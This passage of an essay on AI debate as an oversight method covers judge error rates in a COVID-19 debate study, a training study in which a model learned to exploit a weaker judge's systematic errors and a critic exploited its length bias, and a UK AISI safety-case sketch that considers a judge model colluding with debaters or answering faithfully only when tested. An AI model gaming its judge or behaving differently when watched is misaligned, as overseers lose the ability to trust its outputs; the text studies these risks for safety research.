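Human judges in debates make far more mistakes than most of the theorems allow. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a factual claim about COVID-19 was true, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

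An error rate of about 30% would be low enough for voting if it held for every claim and the errors were independent. A fixed vote of 58 judges would then settle one disputed question with less than a 1% chance of error. But 30% is an average, and there may be some claims that nearly everyone gets wrong. Without a vote, 30% is three times the error that doubly-efficient debate allows in its easiest case, and about 18 times the limit for a five-branch recursion with votes of three. The comparison is a little unfair, since these judges decided a whole debate about a claim chosen to be difficult, while a judge in the theorems decides only one small step. People may do much better on small steps, but this experiment did not test that.

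A verifier also could not rely on the judges' confidence to find their mistakes, because they were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Judges with mainstream views benefited from debate mainly because they rarely abandoned a right answer. They did so in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their sessions with a single adviser. AI judges reached 69.8% accuracy, or 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people.

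Training a model against a judge can make the judge's mistakes much more common. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. On its own, the judge model solved about 66% of such problems. It assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the average of its verdicts. Averaging left the judge's systematic errors in place, and the trained model learned to exploit them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

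Adding an opponent, by training the model to criticise solutions as well, prevented much of this damage. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the right answers. But the critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early experiments its criticisms kept growing and it won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words. Their results support debate in practice, but they also confirm that training shifts the questions put to the judge toward ones it tends to get wrong, as Irving's distinction between natural and induced questions predicts.

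Letting the judge check a few facts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a debater defending a bad drug trial mentions that it had 4,000 patients. The judge confirms this and trusts the debater more, although the number of patients has nothing to do with the flaw. Or suppose the honest debater says that the researchers shared their data promptly, and the record shows that they shared it but doesn't show when. If the judge can get only a yes or a no, a "no" may make a true statement look like a lie. Language models acting as judges have made both kinds of mistake, and have been less accurate with one or two checks than with none. The formal protocols avoid the first mistake by checking only a question on which the verdict depends, but they avoid the second only if that question has a definite answer that the judge can give.

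### What the safety case requires of human input

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. In the sketch, an AI company uses the system internally for AI research, where a few mistakes would do little harm. One assumption is that the judge's answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions the judge actually receives.

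Here M is the computation that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and consult the judge on each path. Its conclusions have to be mostly true. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so its requirement covers only systematic ones. A model will usually answer in place of a person, so the requirement has two parts. It limits how far people's answers can systematically differ from reality, and how far the model's answers can systematically differ from people's.

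If people are systematically wrong on at most 0.5% of questions and the model departs from their judgement on at most another 0.5%, the model is wrong on at most 1%. Establishing either 0.5% limit with 95% confidence would require about 600 randomly chosen questions with no systematic errors.

Finding systematic errors requires asking several people each question, because a single wrong answer may be a slip. If people slip 20% of the time, about 120 of the 600 answers will be wrong even if nobody has a false belief. Two answers per question are enough to estimate the average error rate and the correlation between errors, but not how often the majority is wrong. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.21, the share of questions that people are more likely to get wrong than right could be anywhere from 0% to 27%. With 41 people per question, the majority answer would reliably reveal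 a shared mistake wherever the individual error rate is not too close to one half, but this would require 24,600 answers for the first limit alone.

UK AISI suggests using trial debates as evidence about judges' errors. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' answers with the truth, though good results there may not carry over to questions without a known answer. For those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. The trials would also need debaters who have learned to look for the judge's weak points, or the questions would be too easy. UK AISI doesn't specify how low the systematic error must be, and Irving's discussion with his critics about ε didn't produce a number either.

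The second limit should be easier to test, because people can supply the answers that the model is supposed to predict. UK AISI mainly worries that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A model that recognised the test might answer faithfully during it and differently in real debates. The judge does not have to be more capable than a person, so UK AISI hopes that tests of its reasoning and ability to deceive could show that it is incapable of such a scheme. UK AISI leaves open whether this argument would work for a judge capable enough to be useful.
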